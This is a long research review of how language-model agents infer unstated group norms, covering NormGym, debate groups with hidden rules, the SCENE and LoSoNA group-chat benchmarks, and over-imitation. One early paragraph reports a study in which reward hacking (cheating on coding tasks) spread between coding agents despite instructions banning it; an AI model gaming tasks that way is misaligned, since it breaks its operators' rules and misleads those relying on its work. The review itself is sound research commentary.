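The model's short memory explains why evidence did not accumulate, but not why the model ignored counterexamples on the current screen. The model rewrites its belief at every step and carries it forward, so it could have dropped or weakened the belief as soon as it noticed a counterexample, without remembering all 173 moves. To notice one, it had to compare two lists of positions, match each agent to its color and measure distances, and it may have failed at this before it had to infer anything.

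In other experiments, agents do respond to evidence from their peers when it reaches them as text. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) gave groups of ten agents a choice of 25 options with unknown average payoffs. An agent could look up a peer's last choice and its payoff. In 93 percent of the cases where GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, copied an option, that option was better than any the agent had found alone. The groups still did no better than agents learning alone with the same resources, partly because they stopped trying new options and partly because some agents used up their tokens deciding whom to observe before they could act.

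Li and colleagues did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. The closest evidence about these comes from *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026). Five copies of a model had to predict the same eight hidden mathematical functions, and each copy could query each function only eight times. In one condition, the copies also had a message board but no instruction to use it. On a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1 and a constant guess of zero scores about 0.5, the board raised the score of Google's Argon 4 from 0.63 to 0.94. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained about 0.1 each, while Claude Opus 5.5 posted nothing.

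These messages stayed on the board, and peers wrote them to be read. A newcomer in NormGym has the harder task of interpreting behavior that nobody meant as a message. The results therefore only weakly support the idea that a better record would fix the problem, but they make the idea worth testing.

Unpunished behavior by others can also affect what agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), one accepted case of cheating spread through teams of coding agents that rarely cheated when working alone, even though every agent's instructions banned it.

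### Rules that nobody enforced

The newcomers' final beliefs often included rules that did not exist. GPT-5.6 Sol divided each final belief into separate rules and classified them. Of the rules Opus 5 stated, 43 percent were spurious, meaning that nothing in the true norm implied them. Another 29 percent repeated the task instructions, such as avoiding collisions. As a newcomer, GPT-5.6 Sol stated fewer rules than Opus 5, and 34 percent of them were correct or partly correct.

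For one queue rule, Opus 5 correctly described how to join at the back, wait for the next cell to become free and move toward the counter, but it added a required route to the exit and several areas to avoid. Joint success does not penalize an agent for following such extra rules alongside the real one, as long as it still reaches its goals. This helps explain how Opus 5 could have both the highest score and the most cluttered beliefs.

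For the distractor test, Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave the background agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The agents all left by the same door when the rule was about procedure, and paused after each move when it was about access or allocation.

GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the eight rules, and it never mistook the habit for the rule. It did worse on the other two, which both banned the use of a door. In one, it attributed the pauses to queueing and right of way, and missed the ban on the bottom door.

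This is reasonable evidence against pure over-imitation, but only for rules that the model found easy. A perfect score can only stay the same or fall on a repeat test, so some of the decline on the two door rules may be chance. Repeating the test without the habit would have shown how much of the decline was chance. Opus 5, which added more spurious rules, did not take this test.

### Training a model to infer norms

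Li and colleagues then tried to train the skill. They used Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that never achieved joint success on the test rules without training. They trained it on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17, using four kinds of exercise:

- In norm selection, the model reads a history of the episode and picks the true rule from a list.
- In compliant action, it chooses the next move.
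- In norm judgment, it decides whether another agent's move breaks the rule.
- The fourth exercise mixes compliant action and norm judgment.

For each exercise the model gives four answers, and a program scores them. Training then makes an answer more likely if it scored above the average of the other three:

advantage = answer's score − average score of the other three answers

If one answer out of four is right and scores 1, its advantage is 1, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1/3.

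| Training | Accuracy on its own exercise, before and after | Joint success in NormGym | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 23.5% |
| Norm selection | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Compliant action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Norm judgment | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0% | 23.5% |
| Action and judgment | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The model learned every exercise, but little of this carried over to the full test. The best result was 13.7 percent, or seven successes in 51 tests. Transfer failed most clearly for norm judgment, an exercise that never required the model to choose a move. After this training, the model correctly classified four out of five moves as breaches or permitted, but its performance as a newcomer did not improve.

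Even the seven successes may not reflect better inference from evidence. Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each family, and the test rules were variants of the training rules. Training on several zigzag queues raises a model's prior odds that the next queue will also zigzag. Even after training, the models' beliefs barely changed when other agents complied or were sanctioned.

The training data may be partly to blame. Each exercise contained the episode's history up to that point, including sanctions against other agents, but NormGym's standard memory leaves out those sanctions. If the trained models had only that memory in the tests, they lacked evidence they had been given in training. The researchers also note that they trained only one small model, so larger ones might benefit more.

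*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes an older approach, in which reinforcement-learning agents had access to every sanction in the group. A dedicated component learned to classify behavior as approved or disapproved, and the agents were also motivated to punish what the group punished. Social norms emerged, but the agents learned them by changing their weights rather than by in-context induction.

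Another option is to change what counts as a good answer. The norm-selection exercise rewards a model for naming the true rule even if the evidence so far fits another rule equally well, so it sometimes rewards a lucky guess. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, compared this kind of training with training on the answers of an ideal Bayesian learner. In each of five rounds, their models recommended one of three flights and were then shown which one the user preferred. The model trained on the ideal learner's answers agreed with that learner 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the model trained on the user's true choices.

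This measure favors the first model, since it had learned to copy the ideal learner. But the researchers examined the models' internal activity and found that the second model held more information about the user's preferences than it used in its recommendations. When they transferred the first model's beliefs into the second, the second model's accuracy rose, though not to the first model's level. The method should be possible in NormGym because its 50 rules form a closed list, over which a program could calculate an ideal learner's beliefs.

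Training could also target the habit of ignoring counterexamples. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had models guess a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing new triples. Models often proposed triples that fit their current guess, and those that did this more found the rule less often. The researchers then tried two prompts that psychologists developed for people. With one, the model proposes a triple that is the opposite of the last one in some respect. With the other, it describes both the triples that fit the rule and those that don't. Among six models that reason before answering, the prompts raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent. The second prompt often lowered the success rate of models that don't reason first.

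Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models to behave as if they had received these prompts, and the improvement carried over to a different rule-discovery task. Testing a guess carried no penalty in the number game, but a newcomer in NormGym loses 20 points if its test breaks the rule. It can avoid this penalty by looking for other agents who do what it believes is forbidden and checking whether a red cross appears.

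## A debate group that refuses to answer rule-breakers

In an easier version of the problem, a newcomer hears several rules announced and has to find out which of them the group enforces. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues gave language-model agents this version in *Normative Modules* (2024), two years before NormGym. The newcomer arrives in a farming village called Skymeadow, instructed to "be a good citizen". At the start of each step, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should harvest. The villagers, background agents with fixed behavior, all harvest the same fruit and criticize anyone who doesn't.

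The newcomer has an added component, called a normative module, that prompts the model to judge whether the community would criticize each action it is considering, and whether a given chieftain would. An algorithm then gives more weight to the chieftains whose judgments match the community's. For example, if each mismatch halved a chieftain's weight, three mismatches would reduce it to an eighth.

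When the villagers obeyed only one of several chieftains, the newcomer with the module harvested that chieftain's fruit at least 90 percent of the time in every condition. A newcomer without the module often failed to settle on the right fruit, especially when there were few villagers to criticize it. Sarkar and colleagues also tried a village where the villagers all ignored the only chieftain. With five villagers, the newcomer with the module almost never followed this chieftain, while the one without it often did, despite the criticism. With a single villager, the newcomer sometimes obeyed the chieftain even with the module. Each condition had only three runs.

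These newcomers had help from the chieftains, who stated the candidate rules, and from the villagers, whose criticism could name both the offense and the right fruit. The newcomers therefore had to choose between stated rules rather than infer an unstated one. Wynn and colleagues removed both kinds of help in experiments published in October 2026.

### Reasoning withheld without explanation

Their newcomer and two background agents answer the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice exam questions. The three can exchange their reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds, but the background agents share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its latest message follows a hidden rule. For example, if the rule is to replace "because" with "brimble", a newcomer that sends a correct, well-argued answer containing "because" gets the reply "No response."

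The newcomer is Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, and both background agents are GPT-5-nano. The newcomer has a reason to comply because it answers more questions correctly when it can read the others' reasoning. Ten of the 48 silly rules use invented words, and the rest are requirements such as including a check mark, opening with "Great question!" or writing exactly three paragraphs. In each run the newcomer works through 50 questions, mostly watching the background agents talk to each other at first and mostly taking part later.

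The sanction "No response." is uninformative because it doesn't show what was wrong with the message. The newcomer gets either an answer or a refusal, so each message yields at most one bit of information. Six messages could in principle identify one rule out of 48, because 2⁶ is 64, but only if each one split the remaining candidates about evenly. The newcomer also doesn't have the list of candidates, so it has to find them by watching the background agents, and can then use refusals to test them.

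### Memory alone and four added modules

The simplest newcomer has only a memory, a record of its last ten debates included in its prompt. Its accuracy stayed below 30 percent, lower than when the background agents always shared their reasoning. It rarely followed the rule, even when Claude Sonnet replaced the small model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that remembering past debates is not enough and that an agent needs a component dedicated to learning norms.

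They tested four such modules. Each uses a second language model to edit the newcomer's draft before the background agents see it.

| Module | Evidence it uses | How it works | Does its prompt mention a hidden rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | Conversations between background agents | Edits the draft to match their way of writing | No |
| Infer, then edit | Conversations between background agents | States the rule in one or two sentences, then applies it | Yes |
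| Contrastive | The same, plus debates in which the newcomer got no useful reply | Looks for a rule that separates the two sets, then applies it | Yes |
| Theory of mind | Messages from the background agents and the newcomer | Estimates what each background agent believes the rule is, revises its own guess, then applies it | Yes |

The last column suggests another reason why memory alone failed. The memory-only newcomer's prompt doesn't mention a hidden rule either. The newcomer is told to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others won't engage, which may encourage friendlier messages more than a search for a rule. Direct edit works without being told that a rule exists, but it is explicitly instructed to match the others' messages. Testing a memory-only newcomer with a similar hint would show how much of the improvement comes from the added component and how much from the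 instructions.

Direct edit was the most successful module, and its messages followed the rule 61 percent of the time on average. Results for inferring and then editing varied widely by model, with 63 percent for Gemma 4 31B, 12 percent for GPT-5 Nano and 6 percent for Qwen3 8B. Across all four modules, Gemma averaged 69 percent, GPT-5 Nano 35 percent and Qwen3 36 percent. If every combination of module and model counts equally, these figures imply an average of about 48 percent for the contrastive and theory-of-mind modules together.

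More elaborate social reasoning didn't help much. On six of the rules, Qwen3 8B with the theory-of-mind module complied 20.0 percent of the time. Compliance was 21.1 percent when it also estimated what the background agents thought of the newcomer, 20.9 percent when it reported its confidence instead, and 20.5 percent when it did both. These differences are far smaller than the standard errors of about 15 points. Inferring and then editing produced only 2.1 percent compliance on the same six rules.

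The type of rule also made a large difference. The table shows average compliance, and some of its categories overlap.

| Type of rule | Example | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Small insertion | Include a check mark | 61% |
| Invented word, inserted or in a fixed position | Begin with "gramblix" | About 45% |
| Minimum count | Use "correct" at least twice | 42% |
| Requirement on the whole message | Write fewer than 50 words | 32% |
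| Substitution | Write "drendal" for every "and" | 30% |
| Exact count | Use "true" exactly twice | 17% |

The lowest figures may reflect mistakes in applying the rules rather than in inferring them. A model can know a rule and still break it by missing an "and" it should have replaced or losing count of a word it must use exactly twice. Wynn and colleagues attribute part of the problem to such errors. A control in which the editing models were told the rules would separate the two kinds of failure, but the researchers don't report one.

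The contrastive module's editing prompt required plain text with "no special characters", which probably lowered the module's scores. With Qwen3 8B, the module complied 79 percent of the time when the rule required an asterisk, but never when it required a star emoji. The researchers suggest that such reversals come from how models break text into pieces, from templates they have learned, or from which messages they happened to see. The editing prompt is a simpler explanation, because its instruction conflicts with the emoji rule but arguably not with the asterisk rule.

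It doesn't explain every reversal. With direct edit, Qwen3 8B followed a rule to begin with "gramblix" 62 percent of the time, but an equivalent rule to begin with "zorbax" less than 2 percent. Results for individual rules are therefore a poor guide to how hard a rule is.

### Quirks copied along with the rule

To test for over-imitation, Wynn and colleagues gave individual background agents quirks from the same list as the rules. An agent might always use a star, even though no agent refuses to answer a message without one. The researchers measured how often the newcomer's messages contained at least one quirk.

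The combinations of module and model that followed the rule most often also copied the most quirks. Many copied quirks more often than they followed the rule. The contrastive and theory-of-mind modules, which use evidence of how the group responds to the newcomer, also copied quirks, though somewhat less than inferring and then editing did.

Most of the modules write down the rule they have inferred, so the researchers could check whether the mistake was already in what they wrote. In one case, where the real rule was to include a lightning bolt, the theory-of-mind module's version also required three quirks: a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another, the contrastive module's version left out the required star and included only the "velmish" quirk. More accurate descriptions of the rule were not associated with less copying.

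The comparison between quirks and the rule is somewhat unfair, however, because a message counts as copying quirks if it contains any one of them. A newcomer that followed the rule and copied each of three quirks independently, each half of the time, would follow the rule in 50 percent of messages but show at least one quirk in 87.5 percent (1 − 0.5³ = 0.875). A word as common as "side" can also appear without any copying. The examples of written rules are better evidence of over-imitation, because they show the model treating quirks as requirements.

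Direct edit prompts the model to make the draft consistent with the "communication patterns" in the conversations. A quirk is one of those patterns, so the model is following its instructions when it copies the star. Direct edit's high compliance therefore shows that a system can satisfy many house rules without inferring any of them.

### When copying is costly

An agent could reasonably copy an unnecessary star even if it judged the star to be probably optional, because the star takes up almost no space and leaving it out might lead to a refusal. Wynn and colleagues therefore tried longer quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, giving a timeline of at least six historical events or dividing the reasoning into twelve numbered steps. Messages were limited to 200 words, and both the newcomer and its module were given this limit. An agent that copied the sonnet would have little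 room left for its answer or the required behavior.

Accuracy and compliance both fell steeply for nearly every module and model. For Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the earlier tests, both fell by more than half with every module. They fell most for the combinations of module and model that had copied the most quirks before. The researchers take this as evidence that the models went on copying even when it hurt their performance.

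That is a plausible reading, but a fall in compliance is only indirect evidence of copying. Long quirks also make the background agents' messages harder to interpret, since a single required symbol is easier to miss beside a sonnet. Some quirks, such as numbered steps, look like good practice for an exam question, so a model might use them without inferring that they are group customs. The newcomer's standard prompt also already includes a request for fewer than 200 words, so the cap may have changed less than the description suggests. Adding the same long quirks without any cap would show how much of the fall occurs because copying uses up the word limit.

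Research on children is the basis for calling this behavior unselective. In developmental psychology, over-imitation means copying steps that don't help achieve the goal. In the typical experiment that Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe, a child watches someone perform one necessary and one unnecessary action to get a reward, and most children then copy both. If a puppet leaves out the unnecessary action, children often object that it has made a mistake. They seem to regard the action as how things should be done, not just as a way to get the reward.

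Confusion about what an action does doesn't appear to explain why children copy it. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62 percent of the children copied an unnecessary action at least once, even though the objects were familiar. Older children copied more, and children who had copied an action later rated it as more irrational than those who hadn't. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes a similar increase with age that continues into adulthood. It also suggests that copying might be useful because it lets people quickly learn conventions and rituals that have no obvious function and that they could hardly discover by themselves.

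In a 2016 experiment led by Stefanie Keupp, which Wynn and colleagues cite, preschoolers nevertheless copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying left them worse off. The language models that Wynn and colleagues tested did not copy less when copying had a downside. But children may also copy an action at a considerable material loss if an adult makes clear that the action is itself the goal.

The comparison is also loose because the two tasks require different judgments. The children had to decide whether an unnecessary action was worth the effort, and could usually see that it did nothing to produce the reward. In the debate group, no symbol is naturally connected to getting an answer, so the newcomer can identify the quirks only from who uses them and what happens to messages without them. A closer comparison would put children or adults in the debate group and give them the same evidence.

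### Whether the evidence separated rules from quirks

Wynn and colleagues conclude that current models are good at mimicking behavior but can't identify which behavior a group enforces. That conclusion follows only if the models had enough evidence to identify the enforced behavior.

In principle, a learner could rule out many of the quirks by counting. Suppose one background agent always uses a star and the other never does, so that five of ten messages contain one. If members followed a real rule in 95 percent of their messages, this pattern would divide the odds of a star rule, compared with half of all messages containing a star for some other reason, by (0.25/0.0475)⁵, or about 4,000. The lightning bolt, by contrast, would be in nearly every message, so a careful learner could tell the two apart without seeing a single refusal.

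The modules didn't always present this evidence clearly. The theory-of-mind module had to estimate what each agent believed, but it received the background agents' messages without speaker labels. It could still have detected that some messages lacked the star, and its prompt told it to look for what every background message contained. Its four-part lightning-bolt rule is therefore the strongest example supporting the researchers' conclusion.

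Its prompt also contained a misleading instruction to check whether every message from the newcomer broke the proposed rule. This check is useful at first, but once the newcomer starts using the lightning bolt, its messages comply and the check counts against the correct rule. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

The contrastive module had evidence from refusals, but early refusals provide little information about quirks. The newcomer's first messages contain neither the lightning bolt nor the star, and the background agents refuse to answer them. Comparing those messages with the background agents' own shows that something is missing, but either symbol could be the reason for the refusals.

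Refusals become more informative when the newcomer varies one thing at a time. Suppose it has noticed the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish", and knows that exactly one of them is required. It could find the rule with two messages. The first would include only the lightning bolt and the star. If that got an answer, the second would include only the star, and a reply of "No response." would show that the lightning bolt is required. The modules didn't plan such tests. They applied their whole current description to each draft, so a newcomer that included all four features and got an answer had no reason to drop any of them. Wynn and colleagues point to this gap when they call for systems that check whether a message would still have been refused without a particular behavior.

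### Which model was being tested

Model size alone probably doesn't explain the failures, because the memory-only approach failed with Claude Sonnet as well as with the 4B newcomer. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters tend to repeat a failed action recorded in their context, because the text of the action makes the model more likely to produce it again. The memory-only newcomer might likewise copy the refused messages in its prompt, but it is larger than the models in that study.

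With a module, the 4B model writes the draft, and a second model infers the rule and edits the message. The compliance rates therefore mostly measure the second model, and the strongest one used in the reported comparison of modules was Gemma 4 31B. The newcomer's size matters more for accuracy, because the newcomer still has to answer the exam question. The results are good evidence that these particular models over-imitate with these prompts, but weaker evidence about the best models available at the end of 2026, which nobody has put in the same debate group.

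In the distractor test that Li and colleagues ran in NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the unenforced habit for the rule, which seems to suggest the opposite. But Sol is a much stronger model than those in the modules, and it faced only rules it had already mastered. NormGym's red cross also appears right after the forbidden move, whereas a refusal in the debate group applies to a whole message with many features.

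The two tests also score copying differently. A newcomer that copies a harmless habit can still get a perfect score in NormGym, but the same behavior would count as over-imitation in the debate group. Counting how often Sol copied harmless habits in NormGym, and using Sol as the second model in the debate group, would show whether stronger models are more selective or whether NormGym's score doesn't reflect their copying.

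## Group chats with unstated customs

In the debate group, the only sanction was a refusal to answer. Members of an ordinary group chat can also respond to a breach with an eye-roll emoji, a change of subject or a parody of the offending message. Their customs are harder to separate from a language model's habits than a required "brimble" is, because they concern things the model already does in its own way. If a group of students meets bad exam results with dark jokes, a newcomer that offers sympathy, as most chatbots do, will seem out of place.

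SCENE, which Jacniacki and Bilski published in May 2026, uses this custom and 13 others. Each episode adds the tested model as a newcomer to a chat with three or four scripted personas, all played by the language model Gemini 3 Flash. The personas follow the custom and sanction the newcomer for breaking it, but they are not allowed to state it. Gemini 3 Flash also writes the setting and the participants' descriptions before it receives the custom, so these should not give the custom away.

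The researchers describe the chat to the newcomer and tell it to respond naturally, without mentioning a custom or a test. After each message or reaction from a persona, the newcomer can send a message, react with an emoji or do nothing. It needs all three options because even a polite message can breach the custom. An episode lasts at most eight turns, and several personas can act in each turn. The researchers drew 200 combinations of situation, custom and sanction and ran each one five times per model, for 1,000 episodes with each of six models. Gemini 3 Flash then labeled the demonstrations, breaches, sanctions and repairs in every transcript.

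### Repairs after a sanction

A repair is an apology, a retraction or a switch to the group's way of talking within three turns of a sanction. The table shows how often each model made a repair, along with a correlation explained below.

| Model | Repair rate | Correlation between earlier demonstrations and later breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
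| Gemma 3-27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

The gap between the top and bottom models is too large to be chance, since the 95 percent confidence intervals run from 81.0 to 87.1 for Opus and from 53.5 to 61.6 for Mistral. It's less clear that the sanctions caused the repairs. The personas sanctioned the newcomer in over 99 percent of the episodes with a breach, so there are almost no unsanctioned breaches for comparison. A model that breaks a custom at random in 40 percent of its messages would comply in at least one of its next three messages 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.4³), and a judge could mistake that for a repair.

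One published transcript shows why such customs are hard to infer. The custom is to answer factual questions in a word or a line. Opus, playing an engineer, answers a question about a test environment in 15 words, which the judge labels a breach. A colleague then says she will run another set of tests. The judge counts this as a sanction because she has ignored the long answer, but she might have written the same thing if nobody had done anything wrong. Opus then explains the cause of the bug, and the judge counts this message as a repair, although it is longer than the breach.

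Models made repairs after 80.4 percent of direct callouts but only 61.4 percent of mocking imitations. Jacniacki and Bilski suggest that models often fail to recognize irony as disapproval. A callout also names the offending behavior and may say what to do instead, so a model can follow it as an instruction without inferring anything from the group's behavior. The comparison is somewhat imprecise because the sanction the judge identified matched the assigned type in only 71.6 percent of episodes with a breach. Jacniacki and Bilski attribute most of the mismatches to the judge's labeling.

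### Whether more demonstrations led to fewer breaches

The researchers tested whether the newcomer learns from others by counting the demonstrations before its first breach and calculating what share of its later actions were also breaches. The table gives rank correlations between these two measures, which run from −1 to 1 and are negative if breaches become less common as demonstrations increase. The 95 percent interval is −0.413 to −0.257 for Opus and −0.320 to −0.153 for Gemini. The intervals for the other four models include zero.

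Jacniacki and Bilski interpret the negative correlations as adaptation to evidence. But a newcomer sees more demonstrations the longer it goes before its first breach, so anything that makes breaches rare in an episode will also raise the number of demonstrations.

Suppose a model learns nothing, and breaks easy customs in 10 percent of its replies and hard ones in 50 percent. Each chat has ten replies, with one demonstration before each. In chats where the model breaks a custom before the last reply, it has seen an average of 4.3 demonstrations by the first breach if the custom is easy and 2.0 if it is hard. Its breach rates after that are still 10 and 50 percent. Across all these chats, more demonstrations before the first breach go with fewer breaches afterward, even though the demonstrations had no effect.

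Customs differ in how well they fit a model's habits, which probably accounts for some of the correlation. This could affect all six models, so the lack of a correlation in four of them is some evidence that Opus and Gemini really adapt more. But a model that nearly always breaks the custom at its first opportunity would also show almost no correlation, because its count of demonstrations would hardly vary. The measure also leaves out every episode without a breach, including any in which the newcomer learned the custom by watching and never broke it.

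A better test would set the number of demonstrations in advance. SCENE already includes something similar, since in some episodes a persona breaks the custom and receives a sanction before the newcomer first acts, while in others the newcomer sees no such breach. If newcomers complied more often on their first action after seeing a sanctioned breach, that would be good evidence of learning from others. Jacniacki and Bilski don't report this comparison.

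### Opposite customs and the default style

The 14 customs form seven opposing pairs. The models complied unevenly within some pairs, whereas a model that learned equally well from any group would comply about equally with both customs. Average compliance was 0.993 when the group used informal address and 0.643 when it used formal address. All six models broke the formal custom more often, by 27 to 44 percentage points. They also complied more with customs that call for a substantive reply (0.971) than with those that call for only a reaction (0.826), and more with long answers (0.913) than with short ones (0.817). Each difference favors the style of a typical chatbot, which is friendly, wordy and always ready to reply.

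However, the models were not simply following this style. If every message had to satisfy one custom and break the other, a model with a fixed habit would have compliance rates for the two customs that add up to 1. For forms of address, the rates add up to 1.636. The models may have adapted in many of the formal groups, but messages that address nobody by name break neither custom and probably raise both rates.

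Testing a model in groups with opposite customs doesn't always reveal its default, because the model may never do what the customs govern. In another published transcript, the group marks its jokes with an emoji or a tag so that nobody takes them seriously. Gemini 3.1 Pro spends the episode fixing a billing fault and never makes a joke, so it never breaks the custom. It would presumably also have complied in a group where jokes are left unmarked.

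The default style probably comes from post-training, the stage when developers train a text-predicting model to be a helpful assistant. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared three models before and after this stage on tasks where examples in the prompt have to override the model's expectations, such as predicting how a particular person answers a survey. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, it improved results in 8 of 24 comparisons and worsened them in 2. One proposed explanation is that post-training creates strong priors that a few examples can't easily override.

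Models readily pick up some features of a conversation. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models continue dialogues from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday conversations, and compared each reply with what the original speaker had said. In 62.5 percent of the combinations of model and dataset, the model matched the length of the previous message more closely than the original speaker had. Post-trained models generally adapted less than models without post-training. Following a group's custom is a different skill, though, and can require not matching the previous message, as when the group answers long questions with one word.

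The default can also shift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links it to a particular direction in a model's internal activity, and describes how both deliberate prompts and some natural conversations can move a model away from the default.

### LoSoNA: one reply to a fixed chat

In SCENE, each model's actions change the rest of the chat, so no two models face the same evidence. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, June 2026) avoids this by giving every model the same 38 finished transcripts and asking for a single reply to the last message in each. The transcripts average 27 messages, two or three of which demonstrate the custom.

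In one workplace chat, the unstated custom is to answer questions by pointing to a source. Somebody asks for a command, and a colleague names the file that explains it. Colleagues answer two later questions the same way. Then someone asks which category in the personnel software covers the education stipend. In one of its replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the custom by saying that the HR wiki had the answer. Qwen2.5-72B named a category, as a helpful assistant normally would, and broke the custom.

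The researchers screened the transcripts to exclude customs that a model would follow by default. They gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview a version of each chat without the demonstrations, and discarded the chat if the model's reply followed the custom anyway. They read the remaining chats and kept only plausible ones with clear demonstrations.

This control works best for models that behave like the one used for screening. In one chat that passed, the custom is to defend a member who is insulted. Qwen2.5-72B did so without any hint, but another model might give the same reply because it is usually polite. A model's score with the plain prompt therefore doesn't measure how much it learned from the chat. Running every model on the versions without demonstrations would provide the missing comparison.

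Each of the eight models answered under four prompts:

- The plain prompt asks the model to write its next message as a member of the group.
- The latest-message prompt adds that it should reply only to the last message and use the earlier ones to understand the situation.
- The local-habits prompt also mentions the group's tone, relationships and habits.
- The hint instead mentions how the group tends to respond, and adds that the chat may contain "a repeated local pattern or norm".

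None of the prompts states the custom. The models answered each chat three times with each prompt, and the table shows the percentage of chats in which at least two of the three replies complied.

| Model | Plain | Latest message | Local habits | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 84.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 81.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 47.4 |
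| GPT-5.5 | 34.2 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9 | 31.6 | 28.9 | 36.8 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 23.7 |
| Average | 33.2 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 46.1 |

Compared with the plain prompt, the hint raised Gemini's score by 47.4 points and Fable's by 34.2. It made little difference to GPT-5.5 and none to Qwen, and it lowered Mistral's score by 10.5 points. But the hint also includes the instruction to reply only to the latest message, so the local-habits prompt is a fairer comparison. Compared with that prompt, Gemini and Fable each gained 36.8 points, Opus 4.8 gained 13.2, GPT-5.5 gained 10.5 and Mistral lost 7.9. On average, mentioning local habits alone did not change scores, but suggesting that there was a pattern to find raised them.

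The hint turned 18 of Gemini's 24 failures into successes and none of its 14 successes into failures. Some other models succeeded at new chats but failed at ones they had handled well before, perhaps because they looked for a pattern and followed the wrong one.

### Ability and inclination

Gemini and Fable evidently could infer most of these customs but usually didn't apply them without the hint. The hint doesn't name the custom, so the models had to infer it from the chat. The hint might also have helped by making the models less likely to use their usual style, which would be enough to follow a custom such as showing no enthusiasm. Giving the hint with chats that don't demonstrate the custom would measure this effect.

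It is unclear whether the models that gained little couldn't find the pattern or ignored the hint. Winiarek and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to find earlier messages similar to the last one and imitate the response. They mention that such prompts can bring scores close to the maximum, but exclude them from the results because they reveal the strategy. This suggests that models can easily write a compliant reply, but have difficulty deciding that earlier messages should determine it.

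An ideal learner would also respond to the hint, because it raises the prior odds that a custom exists. Suppose the demonstrations multiply those odds by 50. A learner that starts with a 1 percent probability that a custom exists ends at 34 percent, and may reasonably answer in its usual way. If the hint raises the starting probability to 20 percent, the same demonstrations bring it to 93 percent. A model can therefore weigh the evidence well and still fail without the hint, because it assigns a low prior probability to such customs.

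Some responses scored as failures on LoSoNA may also reflect good judgment. Nobody in the published sample chats is sanctioned for breaking the custom, so the chats don't show whether the group enforces it. Three colleagues who point to a wiki may have a rule against direct answers, or they may not remember the answers. A model that copies them gets full marks either way. High scores with the hint are therefore evidence that a model can find and copy a regularity, but not that it can distinguish a rule from a habit.

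Training can also produce a stubborn default by weakening a model's ability to recognize the alternative, not just its inclination to follow it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favor one side of a difference in values, such as individualism over collectivism. As training continued, the models became worse at taking the other side, even when the prompt described it and told them to take it. Most of these were "can't" failures, in which the model no longer recognized which answer fitted the other side. A smaller share were "won't" failures, in which it recognized the answer but didn't give it. After a little extra training in recognition, one of the models both recognized and followed the other side on more than 90 percent of questions, up from almost none, and mostly kept its default. In LoSoNA, the success of the hint suggests that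 Gemini's and Fable's failures were mainly "won't" failures.

Newcomers in NormGym know from the start that a social norm may apply, and this hint could raise their scores. The memory-only newcomer that Wynn and colleagues tested had no such hint, and LoSoNA's results make it more plausible that this contributed to its failure.

### Who wrote and judged the chats

Language models wrote all the chats in both benchmarks, in English and with one custom at a time. Members of a real group follow many customs at once, some of which conflict or apply only to certain people. Generated chats may also show a custom more neatly than real ones would. Both papers come from researchers at Humalike, a company that sells social skills for AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models lack those skills.

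The judges are Gemini models, and Gemini models are also under test. Gemini 3 Flash judges SCENE, where Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judges LoSoNA, where it came first. Winiarek and colleagues checked 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 85. In 12 of the other 15 cases, the judge had been too strict. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged all the replies again, the main pattern was the same. Fable's large gain is further evidence that Gemini's preference for its own replies doesn't fully explain the effect of the hint. The screening could also distort Gemini's results. It removed chats that a closely related model passed by default, which may have lowered Gemini's score with the plain prompt and left more room for the hint to raise it.

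The set has only 38 chats, so each one is worth 2.6 points. The 95 percent interval for Gemini's gain over the plain prompt runs from 31.6 to 63.2 points, so the gain is clearly large but its exact size is uncertain. Most of the smaller differences between models could be chance. One or two chats per custom are too few to tell which customs are hardest.

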